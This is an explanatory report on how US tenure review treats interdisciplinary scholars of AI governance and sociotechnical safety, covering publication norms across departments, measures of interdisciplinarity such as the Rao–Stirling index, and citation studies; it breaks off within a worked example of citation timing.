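# Interdisciplinary scholars of AI governance and sociotechnical safety in tenure review

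## How tenure review works and how work across fields is measured

Interdisciplinary research combines the methods, concepts or literature of two or more disciplines. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) and society is often interdisciplinary, since one project may draw on computer science, law, philosophy and public policy. However, American universities promote professors mostly through departments, and a department usually covers a single discipline. The most important decision is tenure review, about six years after hiring, when the university either grants the professor a permanent post or ends the appointment.

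Many academics believe that people who work across fields are penalised in tenure review. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), a study of biomedical careers, lists less favourable judgments by tenure committees among the risks of such work, and supports this by citing an article on the training of graduate students. The belief may well be right, but "penalty" covers several losses that occur at different points in a career and appear in different records, and a scholar can suffer one without the others.

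### AI governance and sociotechnical safety

AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and policies that steer how people build and use AI. A government might, for example, require every company that sells it an AI system to study the system's social effects before the sale. Oduro and Kneese recommend roughly this for US federal purchasing in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*. A governance scholar might ask whether the requirement changes which systems agencies buy or only adds paperwork. Answering that would take procurement law, some political science on how agencies respond to rules, and enough computer science to tell a serious evaluation from a thin one.

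Sociotechnical safety research treats the harms of AI as products of the system together with the people and institutions around it. In their brief for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro and Kneese use Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe's example of two self-driving car crashes. In both cases, US accident investigators concluded that the vehicle had appropriate technical safety measures, but that the human operators had rarely used them or had used them hesitantly. The research question, which an engineer who examined only the car would miss, is why the operators did not use these measures more readily, and whether different training, shifts or displays would have changed that.

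The two fields overlap and many scholars work in both. For tenure, the label probably matters less than which department reads the file.

### From dossier to provost

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on the US norm in the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which limits probation to seven years and calls for at least a year's notice if the appointment is to end. Together, these rules put the decision in the sixth year, and a candidate who is denied tenure normally works one more year and leaves.

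Universities extend the tenure clock, but on narrow grounds. Stanford University's *Chapter 2* (2026), the part of its faculty handbook on appointments, extends the seven years for unpaid leave or the arrival of a child, but not for a sabbatical or a salaried period of pure research. It does not include learning a second discipline as a ground for extension.

According to the University at Albany's *Overview of the Tenure & Promotion Review Process*, a case takes about 15 months and typically opens in the middle of the fifth year. The candidate and the department first assemble the dossier that everyone later uses to judge the case: publications, the candidate's statements, the teaching record and the external letters. An external letter is a confidential assessment by a senior scholar at another university, and the department has more say than the candidate in who writes it. In *Review of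 External Promotion & Tenure Review Letters*, Cervato, Bilen-Green and colleagues checked the rules of 146 US universities in the top tier of research activity and found that all require such letters, with six a common target. The letters serve partly to inform people further up, who may lack the time or specialist knowledge to judge the research themselves.

The candidate's tenure home, the department or school that will hold the tenure, votes first. Colorado State University's *Administrator and Committee Guide for Tenure and Promotion Application* (2025) lays out the usual order: a departmental committee votes and explains its majority and minority views, the department head writes a separate recommendation, and the case goes to the dean and then the provost, the university's chief academic officer. If the candidate holds a joint appointment, a post that two or more units share, the head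 of the other unit adds an evaluation before the dean sees the file. At many universities, a college faculty committee reviews the case between the department and the dean. At the University at Albany, most cases go through such a committee and then a university-wide one, and a case continues after a negative vote at any level unless the candidate withdraws it. Albany's president makes the decision, subject to the chancellor's confirmation; elsewhere the provost makes the final decision.

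These layers have different jobs. Colorado State University gives the critical analysis of research mainly to the letter writers and the candidate's own unit, while everyone above them judges "how well the case has been made". At Lehigh University, almost no substantive new information may be added to the dossier after it leaves the department. So if a department misreads work that lies partly outside its discipline, later reviewers will mostly see the work through that misreading. They have to work from the same file, but they can still overrule the department, and a college committee with members from several disciplines might be more willing to do so.

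Open disagreement is unusual in department votes. Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, assembled 1,804 decisions from six US universities, about half of them promotions to full professor. Roughly 76% of the department votes were unanimous in the candidate's favour, and the average share of negative votes was 8%. A penalty that acted only through votes would therefore appear in a small minority of cases. Vote counts also omit anyone who left before the review, perhaps because a mentor had warned that it would go badly.

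In Italy and Spain, a candidate for a professorship needs national accreditation before a university can select them. The assessors are organised by field, so a scholar who works across fields has to choose which field's assessors to face. In the United Kingdom, a lecturer usually gets an open-ended post after a few years' probation. Promotion is a separate application, and an unsuccessful applicant keeps their job. The American system is harsher than the British one in that respect, because a single decision determines both rank and employment.

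### Production, citation and evaluation penalties

A production penalty means fewer published papers because work across fields takes longer. The scholar has to learn a second literature, find collaborators and agree with them on what counts as evidence. The loss builds up during the probationary years, and the committee sees a shorter publication list. Because the tenure clock is fixed, this can damage the scholar's case even if no evaluator is biased.

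A citation penalty means that interdisciplinary work receives fewer or later citations than comparable work within one discipline. Timing matters as much as the total, because a paper published in a professor's fourth year has one or two years to gather citations before the dossier closes. If readers find the paper slowly, it will look weak then, even if it catches up by year ten.

Tenure reviewers assess citations partly through the h-index, the largest number h such that the scholar has h papers with at least h citations each. *Inequality in measuring scholarly success* recounts how the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005 and suggested, with wide error bars, that about 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university. Typical values differ between and within disciplines, so the same record can look weak to a computer scientist and strong to a philosopher.

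People disagree about how much committees rely on such numbers. *Faculty appointments and the record of scholarship*, from 2013, reports that the chemist Richard Zare believes elite American universities rely chiefly on confidential letters. It also reports a survey by the journal *Nature* in which three-quarters of the 150 readers who responded thought metrics played a part in hiring, while administrators contacted by *Nature* tended to downplay them. A self-selected sample of 150 is weak evidence, and the two sides could both be right, because a letter writer can look up a citation count without mentioning it.

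An evaluation penalty occurs when reviewers or committees judge an interdisciplinary record more harshly than a single-discipline record of equal strength. In a tenure case, it can appear in the external letters and again in the department vote. The wording of the request for letters may contribute. Of the 52 request templates that Cervato and colleagues found at top-tier research universities, 42 asked the letter writer to compare the candidate with other scholars. Someone who publishes on AI audits in both law reviews and machine-learning venues has no obvious comparison group.

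In practice these losses are hard to separate. When a journal referee rejects a paper because it belongs to neither field, that is an evaluation penalty, but by tenure review it appears only as a missing publication, which looks like slow production. A study that compares candidates with equal publication records therefore measures how the committee treated them and misses how referees' earlier decisions affected those records. A study that ignores publication records measures all the losses together. Both designs are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

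### Two measures of interdisciplinarity

To compare scholars, researchers need to measure how far a piece of work crosses fields. Most use the paper's reference list, assuming that references show which bodies of knowledge the paper builds on.

The simpler measure is the share of references outside the paper's main discipline. Berkes and colleagues sort references into 14 broad disciplines, treat the most frequent one as the main discipline, and subtract its share from 1. An invented paper on liability for AI systems, with 50% of its references in computer science, 30% in law and 20% in philosophy, would have an outside share of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The biomedical papers in their study averaged 0.398 with a standard deviation of 0.208, so the invented paper would be about half a standard deviation above average.

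The outside share takes no account of how far apart the fields are. The Rao–Stirling index does. As *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) relates, Rao proposed it in mathematical biology in 1982, and Stirling recommended it in 2007 as a general measure of diversity in science and technology. The formula is

Δ = Σ p_i × p_j × d_ij

where p_i and p_j are the shares of references in fields i and j, and d_ij is the distance between those fields, from 0 for the same field to 1 for fields with nothing in common. There is an easy way to read it: draw two references at random from the list, putting the first one back before drawing again, and the index is the distance you should expect between their fields.

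For the liability paper, the assumed distances are 0.8 between computer science and law, 0.7 between computer science and philosophy, and 0.4 between law and philosophy.

| Pair of fields | Product of shares | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and law | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 |
| Computer science and philosophy | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.070 |
| Law and philosophy | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.024 |

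The contributions add up to 0.214. The formula counts each pair in both orders (computer science then law, law then computer science), which doubles the sum to 0.428. An author who counts each pair once would report 0.214 for the same paper.

If half the paper's references were instead in computer science and half in statistics, with an assumed distance of 0.2 between the two fields, the outside share would still be 0.5, but the index would fall to 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The two versions of the paper have the same outside share but very different index values, so a finding about "interdisciplinary" work can depend on which measure a study used.

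Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between fields. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 144 disciplines and treats two as similar when papers in both cite the same fields in similar proportions. Its index is 1 − Σ S_ij × p_i × p_j, where S is similarity, which equals the formula above if distance is 1 − S. *Journal Maps* instead measures distance on a two-dimensional map of journals, as a fraction of the map's diagonal. Scores from studies that use different maps or lists of fields are not comparable.

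Researchers also disagree about what the index captures. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) follows Stirling in splitting diversity into variety (how many fields), balance (how evenly the references are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the fields are). *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the formula has only two factors, one for distance and one that mixes variety with balance. For example, if every distance is set to 1, a paper split evenly between two fields scores 0.5, and so does a paper with two-thirds of its references in one field and one-sixth in each of two others, even though their outside shares are 0.5 and 0.33.

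For AI scholars, the more practical worry is that the measure may not cover their work. Zheng and colleagues classify references by journal and score a paper only if it has at least five classified references, so a governance paper that mostly cites statutes, technical standards and company reports may not qualify. They also excluded people with PhDs in the arts and humanities, probably including most philosophers, because the databases cover that literature poorly.

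Both Berkes and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues score a scholar by taking the median score of that scholar's papers from around the time of the doctorate. This works for someone whose every paper mixes fields, but it gives a near-zero score to someone who alternates between purely technical and purely legal papers, because each of those papers scores near zero. Zheng and colleagues repeated their analysis with a pooled version of the score and got similar results, which suggests that such cases did not account for their findings, though alternation may be more common in AI governance than in the fields they studied.

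A professor can also count as interdisciplinary by taking a job outside the field of their PhD. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, 22.0% of newly hired faculty had done so. Reference lists do not show this. A philosopher who joins a computer science department but still cites only philosophers is interdisciplinary in this sense but scores close to zero on both measures.

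## What AI governance and sociotechnical safety scholars publish, and how departments count it

A tenure committee usually starts with the candidate's list of publications and where each one appeared. The lists of scholars in AI governance and sociotechnical safety can be hard to assess because they include computer science conferences, law reviews, and journals of philosophy, political science and public policy, and an outlet that one department admires may be unknown to another.

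### Where the work appears

Much of the work appears at computer science conferences, which publish full papers after peer review. Two of them, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), specialise in the social side of AI. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists publish there alongside computer scientists.

Large machine-learning conferences also publish governance papers. In *Position*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with what existing technical methods could do. They pointed out, for example, that US and EU rules required developers to report very large training runs, although nobody had a method for checking whether such a run was under way. The two equal lead authors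 worked at Stanford's computer science department and the London School of Economics. A computer science committee would recognise ICML but might ask whether interpreting legal texts is machine-learning research, while a law faculty able to judge the interpretation might not know that ICML is hard to get into.

Legal scholars write mostly for law reviews, journals that law schools publish and their students edit. The students choose the articles and check the footnotes, and few reviews send submissions to expert referees. The articles are often over 20,000 words and usually have one author. Philosophers and political scientists send shorter articles to refereed journals, where a decision can take many months.

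### Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes with whom in the two fields, but they covered only conferences. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues, including FAccT and AIES. They searched for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By "safety" they mean mainly technical work on controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophe. By "ethics" they mean work on bias, accountability and other harms of systems already in use. Sociotechnical safety is closer to their ethics group, though it overlaps with both.

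They called a paper pure if all its matching terms came from one list. By that definition, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If the same people had paired up at random, the figure would have been roughly half.

The 83.1% may overstate the divide, because 51.0% of those 4,564 authors had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their camp. The three percentages are consistent to one decimal place if the calculation has only two groups, with about 47 of every 100 collaborations joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore apparently either excluded the mixed authors from this calculation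 or assigned each of them to a camp. If they excluded the mixed authors, the 83.1% describes only people whose papers never used the other camp's terms.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two camps depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few people write with very many others. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could be linked within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is better evidence that the camps are separate.

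For tenure, this gap probably matters less than the one between departments, since a professor can move from safety to ethics without leaving computer science. The study's 12 venues include no law reviews or philosophy journals, so it captures joint work by a lawyer and an engineer only if they sent it to one of these conferences.

Roytburg and Miller also did not check whether the 609 mixed papers gather fewer citations than the rest. They chose co-authorship as their measure because they consider citations a noisy sign of how readers received a paper.

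### What each department expects

Computer science is unusual in publishing mainly at conferences, and its professional bodies explain this to the rest of the university. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) wrote *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* as guidance for the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. They say that competitive conferences may accept fewer than 20% of submissions, and that the field values conference papers at least as highly as journal articles. They give no standard number of papers. In some areas a whole PhD produces two or three, while in others a student may publish several a year.

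Conventions for author order also vary. Many subfields list authors by contribution, theorists list them alphabetically, and some groups put the senior researcher last. Informatics Europe (2024), an association of European computing departments, recommends in a draft report that evaluators disregard author order unless clear guidelines exist, and that authors state what each of them did. A scholar who publishes across subfields might be third of four authors on one paper because of a small role and on another because of alphabetical order.

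The official advice is to weigh quality over quantity. In the longer *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), the same group admits that this is difficult, because the field has grown so broad and publishes so much that colleagues may be unable to assess a whole record critically, and some count papers instead. The group also acknowledges that interdisciplinary candidates may not meet the common requirement of national or international prominence in a single discipline, and may instead be leaders in several neighbouring communities, at a lower level in each. When a candidate's field has very different norms from the department's, Amato and colleagues recommend, but cannot require, that the department document how it will judge the candidate by that field's criteria.

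Some law schools do set a minimum number of publications, and it can be small. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock law school's *publication requirements for promotion and tenure* call for at least two law review articles or their equivalent. The committee must judge them a significant contribution to legal scholarship, and pieces in bar magazines normally do not qualify. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Section IV.B* also sets a minimum of two but accepts articles in other fields' peer-reviewed journals, which helps someone who also writes for philosophers. A leading research law school would probably expect more than two.

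At Lewis & Clark, work accepted for publication before the scholar started there can supplement the required articles but not replace them. The same applies to policy papers and legal briefs. The rule on earlier work could hurt someone who did their best governance writing as a postdoc. Amato and colleagues report that in computing, 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had been postdocs, up from 15% in 2018.

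Students select most law review articles, so tenure review may be the first time that experts formally assess them. At Lewis & Clark Law School, both colleagues within the school and external reviewers assess the candidate's work. In computer science or philosophy, referees have already approved most of the publications in the dossier. A law professor on a committee with computer scientists may therefore have to explain why an unrefereed publication deserves any weight.

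Philosophers usually publish refereed articles, often alone, and some also write books. Arizona State University (2020) advises philosophers who have published a monograph to publish refereed articles as well, and wants the book to come from a respected university or academic press. Edited anthologies and special issues count for less than original research. The university judges co-authored and single-authored work by the same standards. That should protect a philosopher who writes with engineers, although colleagues who always write alone may still wonder which ideas are the philosopher's.

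Policy schools are harder to generalise about because they often employ economists, political scientists and lawyers together, and each group has its own idea of a good record. Most value refereed articles, and some political scientists also look for a book from a university press. A governance scholar might fit in better at a policy school than in a single-discipline department, but the outcome could depend on which colleagues sit on the committee.

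### One invented record in three departments

A hypothetical candidate for tenure has ten publications, all about how to audit AI systems. Six are papers at peer-reviewed computer science conferences, four at FAccT and two at ICML. Two are articles in student-edited law reviews, and two are in refereed philosophy journals. The conference papers have four or five authors each, and the candidate is first author on three of them. The candidate is the sole author of both law articles and one philosophy article. All ten publications appeared in the six years before the review.

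The table shows how three departments might sort the ten items on a first reading. The law school follows Lewis & Clark's rule on journals in other fields.

| Department | Counts readily | Needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 6: the conference papers | 4: the law and philosophy articles |
| Law | 4: the law and philosophy articles | 6: the conference papers |
| Philosophy | 2: the philosophy articles | 8: the conference papers and law articles |

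In computer science, the judgement depends on the comparison group. The candidate's six papers in six years look healthy in a subfield where a five-year PhD produces two or three. But if the committee compares the candidate with machine-learning researchers who publish three a year, a typical peer has 18. The committee might also regard the FAccT papers as less technical than the ICML ones and wonder whether the candidate is still a computer scientist. The candidate could reply that Amato and colleagues want departments to recognise unconventional work from interdisciplinary projects, even law briefs and museum exhibits, so refereed philosophy articles should earn some credit.

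The law school is likely to be the most impressed. It requires two articles, and the candidate has four, plus six conference papers that show technical knowledge few law professors have. Under the rule at UALR, though, the candidate would have only two if the committee did not accept the philosophy articles as equivalent. If it also decided that one of the law articles was really about software and contributed little to legal scholarship, the candidate would fall below the minimum.

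Philosophers would probably find the record thin, because two refereed articles in six years is low for a research department, even with full credit for the co-authored one. Philosophers mostly use conferences to present unfinished work, so a committee member who does not know computing could mistake the six conference papers for talks. Someone would have to explain that each is a finished publication that passed competitive peer review.

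A specialist with ten items of the same quality in one field would not have to make these arguments, so the candidate faces an evaluation penalty in all three departments, even if no committee member is hostile to interdisciplinary work. Discounting the outside items may be reasonable. A philosophy department may be unable to tell a good FAccT paper from a weak one, and it needs colleagues who can teach and supervise philosophy. But if it hired the candidate to work across fields, it should have expected a record like this.

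Concentrating on one field would have been the candidate's safest route to tenure, but it would probably have meant giving up some of the legal and philosophical work. Scholars whom Bestavros, Dogan and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* advise junior colleagues to meet the standard of their main field first.

### Judging three chosen works

The number of publications would matter less if committees considered fewer works. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, November 2026) quotes a proposal for hiring from a group of faculty in theoretical computer science. They want committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand these works, for instance through a talk at the board. The complexity theorist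 Lance Fortnow worries that AI will lengthen publication lists that were already growing, because it makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, and that evaluators too often just count publications.

The proposal covers hiring in one part of computer science. If tenure committees adopted it, the effect on the hypothetical candidate would depend on when the ten items were published. If four appeared before July 2026 and six after, the committee would consider seven, the four early ones and three of the later six. It would consider only three items from a scholar whose entire record came after that date.

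In computer science, the limit would help the candidate. A rival with 18 recent papers would also have to choose three, so the difference in output and the resulting production penalty would largely disappear. However, a candidate who wants to persuade computer scientists would sensibly choose three conference papers. The law and philosophy articles, which may have taken half of the six years, would then play no part in the decision. Choosing one work from each field would show the candidate's range, but the committee could judge only one of them with confidence.

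The test of understanding might suit scholars who know more than one field. It could also expose someone who left the technical half of a paper to co-authors, although a lawyer and an engineer may have good reasons to divide the work that way. A committee would need to decide beforehand whether it expects the candidate to defend the whole paper or only their own part.

Some European institutions already judge researchers on a few selected works. In a personal blog post, *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes hiring committees that ask each applicant for three papers, and adds that German and Dutch research funders also assess a small selection. Applicants often send their most prominent papers, but they can choose ones that show the breadth of their work. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on used this format, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.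 A short list also does not guarantee careful reading. Fortnow, as a department chair, had applicants upload a single paper and is not sure that colleagues always read it.

### The missing data on tenure outcomes

There appears to be no public dataset of tenure outcomes for scholars of AI governance or sociotechnical safety. Without one, nobody can determine how often these scholars receive tenure, or whether they receive it less often than colleagues with similar records in a single field.

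Such a dataset would be hard to build. These scholars work in many departments, so a researcher would first have to decide who belongs to the group, perhaps with a keyword search like the one Roytburg and Miller used. That search would miss people who publish only in law reviews or philosophy journals. The researcher could then match names to university staff lists from successive years, but the lists would show only that someone had left. A professor who leaves in year six may have been denied tenure or taken a better-paid job at an AI company.

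University records would settle that question, but they are confidential and would include few cases from the field. Only about half of the 1,804 decisions that Masters-Waage and colleagues assembled were tenure cases. If one in a hundred of those concerned an AI governance scholar, which is only a guess, the collection would contain about nine cases from the field. One or two refusals among nine could easily be due to chance.

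## Citation studies: is interdisciplinary work undercited?

Interdisciplinary work is generally not undercited. Most large studies find that interdisciplinary papers receive about as many citations as other papers or more. Some kinds do worse, including papers that join very distant fields or divide their references evenly between fields, and many AI governance papers probably do both. There is also evidence of a production penalty, meaning that interdisciplinary researchers publish fewer papers, which may matter more for tenure than any shortage of citations.

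### More citations, fewer papers

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists and about 32,000 of their articles. All belonged to university research centres that worked with industry and were funded by the US National Science Foundation. They scored each article with a version of the Rao–Stirling index covering 244 fields, then averaged the scores for each scientist. They compared this average with the number of articles the scientist had published by 2005 and the citations those articles had received by 2010.

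Leahey and colleagues found that a rise of 0.1 on the interdisciplinarity index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with about 7.7% fewer articles over a career and 6.9% more citations. They estimated that a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity would have 24 articles and 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations at the 20th percentile. If the same proportion held for someone who would otherwise have ten papers at tenure review, the loss would be less than one paper. Leahey and colleagues had no data on tenure, so they could not tell whether the extra citations make up for the missing articles.

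Individual scientists published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the drop in output does not seem to be due to slower researchers choosing interdisciplinary topics. The results also held for the youngest fifth of the sample, who were at most 13 years past the PhD.

Leahey and colleagues looked at both the review process and the research itself to find out where the time goes. Among 711 articles in two journals, they found no link between an article's interdisciplinarity and its time under review. This is a weak test, because the two journals had similar average scores (0.64 and 0.59) and the data left out any time an article had spent at journals that rejected it. The researchers also traced working papers that some of the scientists had posted online. Those later published were, if anything, slightly more interdisciplinary than the rest.

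They concluded that most of the delay comes before submission. In a survey with 68 responses, scientists reported less clear communication on more interdisciplinary projects, but the difference was only marginally significant. Teams whose members had written together before lost less output. One scholar, who had trained in a second field after getting tenure, attributed the slower pace to "trying to think through two separate disciplinary concerns".

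The production penalty depended on how far apart the fields were. When Leahey and colleagues counted the fields a scientist cited without considering the distance between them, the penalty disappeared, and scientists who cited more fields published more. Scientists who wrote in several fields but kept each article within one also published more. So an AI scholar who alternates between technical papers and law articles may lose less time than one who combines both in every paper. However, the sample was mostly natural scientists and engineers, and learning to write for law reviews is probably harder than moving between two branches of engineering.

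The production penalty was small or absent in fields where interdisciplinary work was common. AI governance might be such a field, but a computer science or philosophy department might not belong to one.

### Poorly cited papers

Leahey and colleagues also found that citations varied more among a scientist's more interdisciplinary papers. The standard deviation averaged 30.4 citations for the more interdisciplinary half of a scientist's papers and 24.2 for the rest. They describe this as more hits and more flops, but a few very successful papers can produce a large standard deviation, so the figure is better evidence of hits than of flops.

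Berkes and colleagues tested whether interdisciplinary papers are more likely to flop, using about 2.2 million biomedical papers published up to 2010. They defined a flop as a paper with 11 or fewer citations by 2018, which put it in the least-cited quarter, and measured interdisciplinarity as the share of references outside the main discipline. Their regression compared papers by the same researcher and adjusted for the year of publication. The probability of a flop was 11.7 percentage points lower for a paper with only outside references than for one with no outside references. For a more realistic difference of one standard deviation (0.208), it was about 2.4 percentage points lower.

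Most of this advantage came from the difference between papers that cited only one discipline and all the others. Papers with no outside references were 18.1 percentage points more likely to flop. When Berkes and colleagues adjusted for that, the effect of further interdisciplinarity fell from 0.117 to 0.042, or about 0.9 points per standard deviation. Citing a second discipline at all seems to matter much more than citing it heavily. The regression did not adjust for the number of references, so part of the gap may also come from short papers, which have few references and often few citations.

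For researchers whose early work was more interdisciplinary than the median, single-discipline papers were about 21 points more likely to flop, compared with 16.5 points for researchers who had started out more specialised. A junior AI scholar who follows the usual advice to satisfy one field first might therefore gain acceptance in the department but lose some readers.

In *Unlocking the Secrets of Interdisciplinary Research*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by another method. From 1.05 million articles published in 2005, they matched interdisciplinary articles with single-discipline ones that had similar team sizes, journals and numbers of references. The interdisciplinary articles generally received more citations over ten years. In physics and chemistry they had no advantage, and single-discipline articles often did better. The study left out sociology and history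 for lack of data.

### Distant fields and even balance

*The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest evidence of a citation penalty. It covers 23,926 articles published between 2008 and 2013 by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida, and counts citations over five years. Its regression compares articles by the same author and adjusts for field and year, so an author's general reputation should not explain the results.

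They scored variety (out of 292 fields), balance and disparity separately instead of using a single index. Balance has a maximum of 1. For example, three fields with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have a balance of 0.94, while three with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have a balance of 0.58.

Fontana and colleagues report that a 10% rise in variety was associated with 5.38% more citations, a 10% rise in balance with 35.20% fewer, and a 10% rise in disparity with 11.38% fewer. The last two figures are too large because the regression used the logarithm of one plus the score, so the published percentages correspond to a 10% rise in that sum. That would raise an average paper's balance from 0.84 to 1.02, which is impossible. With the same coefficients, a 10% rise in the score itself is associated with about 18% fewer citations for balance and 5% fewer for disparity.

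A 10% rise is also a much bigger step in balance than in variety, because papers differ only a little in balance but widely in variety. The last column below applies the study's coefficients to an average paper that moves up by one standard deviation.

| Component | Mean | Standard deviation | Change in citations for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 37.06 | 19.54 | about +26% |
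| Balance | 0.84 | 0.09 | about −20% |
| Disparity | 0.68 | 0.07 | about −5% |

An even balance among the cited fields reduced citations considerably, distance between those fields reduced them slightly, and citing many fields increased them. A paper above average on all three would receive roughly the average number of citations. Some of this may again reflect the length of the reference list, since the regression did not adjust for it. A long list tends to cover more fields, and a short one can easily look balanced.

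Fontana and colleagues suggest that a balanced paper has no obvious community of readers. A paper on AI audits that is mainly computer science, with some law, will reach computer scientists. If it is half law and half computer science, each group may think it belongs to the other. The balanced papers in Florida reached a wider range of fields but received fewer citations in total. This is a disadvantage in tenure review, since a committee is more likely to check the total than the range.

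The pattern was similar in the university's liberal arts, engineering, health and agricultural units. But the sample had only 508 computer science papers, 29 in political science and 20 in philosophy, and law was not one of its main categories. The sample therefore provides little evidence of how philosophers or lawyers cite work on AI.

Other studies have found that papers at both extremes of interdisciplinarity are cited less. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, examined all the papers from 2000 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. Across all disciplines, they found no clear correlation between a paper's citations and the share of its references to other disciplines. Within every discipline, however, both highly specialised and highly interdisciplinary papers received relatively few citations. *Role of Interdisciplinarity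 in Computer Sciences* (2017) reports the same pattern in computer science, where papers at either extreme were also less likely to be among the 5% most cited.

These results are compatible with those of Berkes and colleagues, who fitted a straight line with a separate term for papers with no outside references. A straight line can show citations rising with interdisciplinarity overall even if they fall among the most interdisciplinary papers. The computer science result is probably the most relevant to an AI scholar in a computer science department, and it suggests that borrowing moderately from other fields is safer than writing a paper that doesn't clearly belong to any field.

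### Which papers enter the average

A paper's impact may also depend on the type of grant that funded it. Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, linked 350,000 research grants from 26 countries to 1.3 million papers. Interdisciplinary papers generally had high impact, but those funded by interdisciplinary grants had substantially less. Interdisciplinary grants also produced fewer papers on average. Highly interdisciplinary papers funded by grants firmly within one discipline were the most successful.

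Park and colleagues conclude that good interdisciplinary research needs deep expertise in a discipline. That may be true, but researchers who win disciplinary grants may also differ from those who win interdisciplinary ones in ways that affect citations whatever the topic. Either way, the favourable average may not apply to an AI governance scholar who relies on special interdisciplinary programmes.

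A large study can also seem to show more than it does. James, Rodriguez and Miller (2025), in *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential*, analysed more than 15 million papers and found that those with a broader and more diverse knowledge base received more citations in every field. But they measured breadth and diversity only by counting references. A law article with 200 references, all to other law articles, would score higher than a paper with 20 references spread over law, philosophy and computer science. The study therefore links longer reference lists to more citations, but it does not test whether interdisciplinary work is cited more.

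All these studies are also limited because they count citations only to published papers. The University of Michigan School of Information makes this point in presenting a study of which submissions journals accept. Suppose that researchers write 100 interdisciplinary papers and 100 single-discipline papers of equal quality, and that journals publish the best 30 interdisciplinary papers and the best 50 single-discipline ones. The published interdisciplinary papers will be better on average and will probably gather more citations, because referees treated that group more harshly. Interdisciplinary papers can therefore be cited more even when referees penalize them, and the penalty might even be the reason.

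The working papers that Leahey and colleagues traced show no sign of such a filter, but those papers came from only 63 authors. A similar problem arises with researchers who stop publishing early, as the most interdisciplinary ones in the biomedical sample tended to do, because they contribute few papers to these averages.

### A later peak and a six-year clock

Interdisciplinary papers also tend to reach their citation peak later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research*, give the example of Derek de Solla Price's 1976 paper on why a few publications collect most of the citations. The paper was in the top 1% of that year's papers for interdisciplinarity. It attracted little notice for two decades, then was cited much more after 2000, probably because network science grew.

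To see whether this was typical, Zhang and colleagues sorted journal articles published before 2007 into three equal groups by Rao–Stirling score. They plotted each group's average citations per year for ten years after publication. Citations peaked in year seven for the most interdisciplinary third, year five for the middle third and year three for the least interdisciplinary third.

Individual papers differed by less than four years, a gap that would be serious for someone on a tenure clock. Among papers with a clear citation peak, the least interdisciplinary 5% took an average of 7.1 years to reach it, and the most interdisciplinary 5% took 8.6 years. After adjusting for field, team size, journal and the authors' standing, Zhang and colleagues estimated that highly interdisciplinary papers took 8.6% longer to peak, or roughly eight months on a wait of about seven and a half years. The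 delay was smaller for large teams, but it persisted for well-known authors and in prestigious journals.

Delayed citations can make a big difference to a tenure dossier. Suppose two assistant professors each publish one paper at the start of every year for five years. Every paper gets 52 citations in its first ten years, but one professor's papers are cited most in their third year and the other's in their seventh.

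| Year after publication | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Late peak | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

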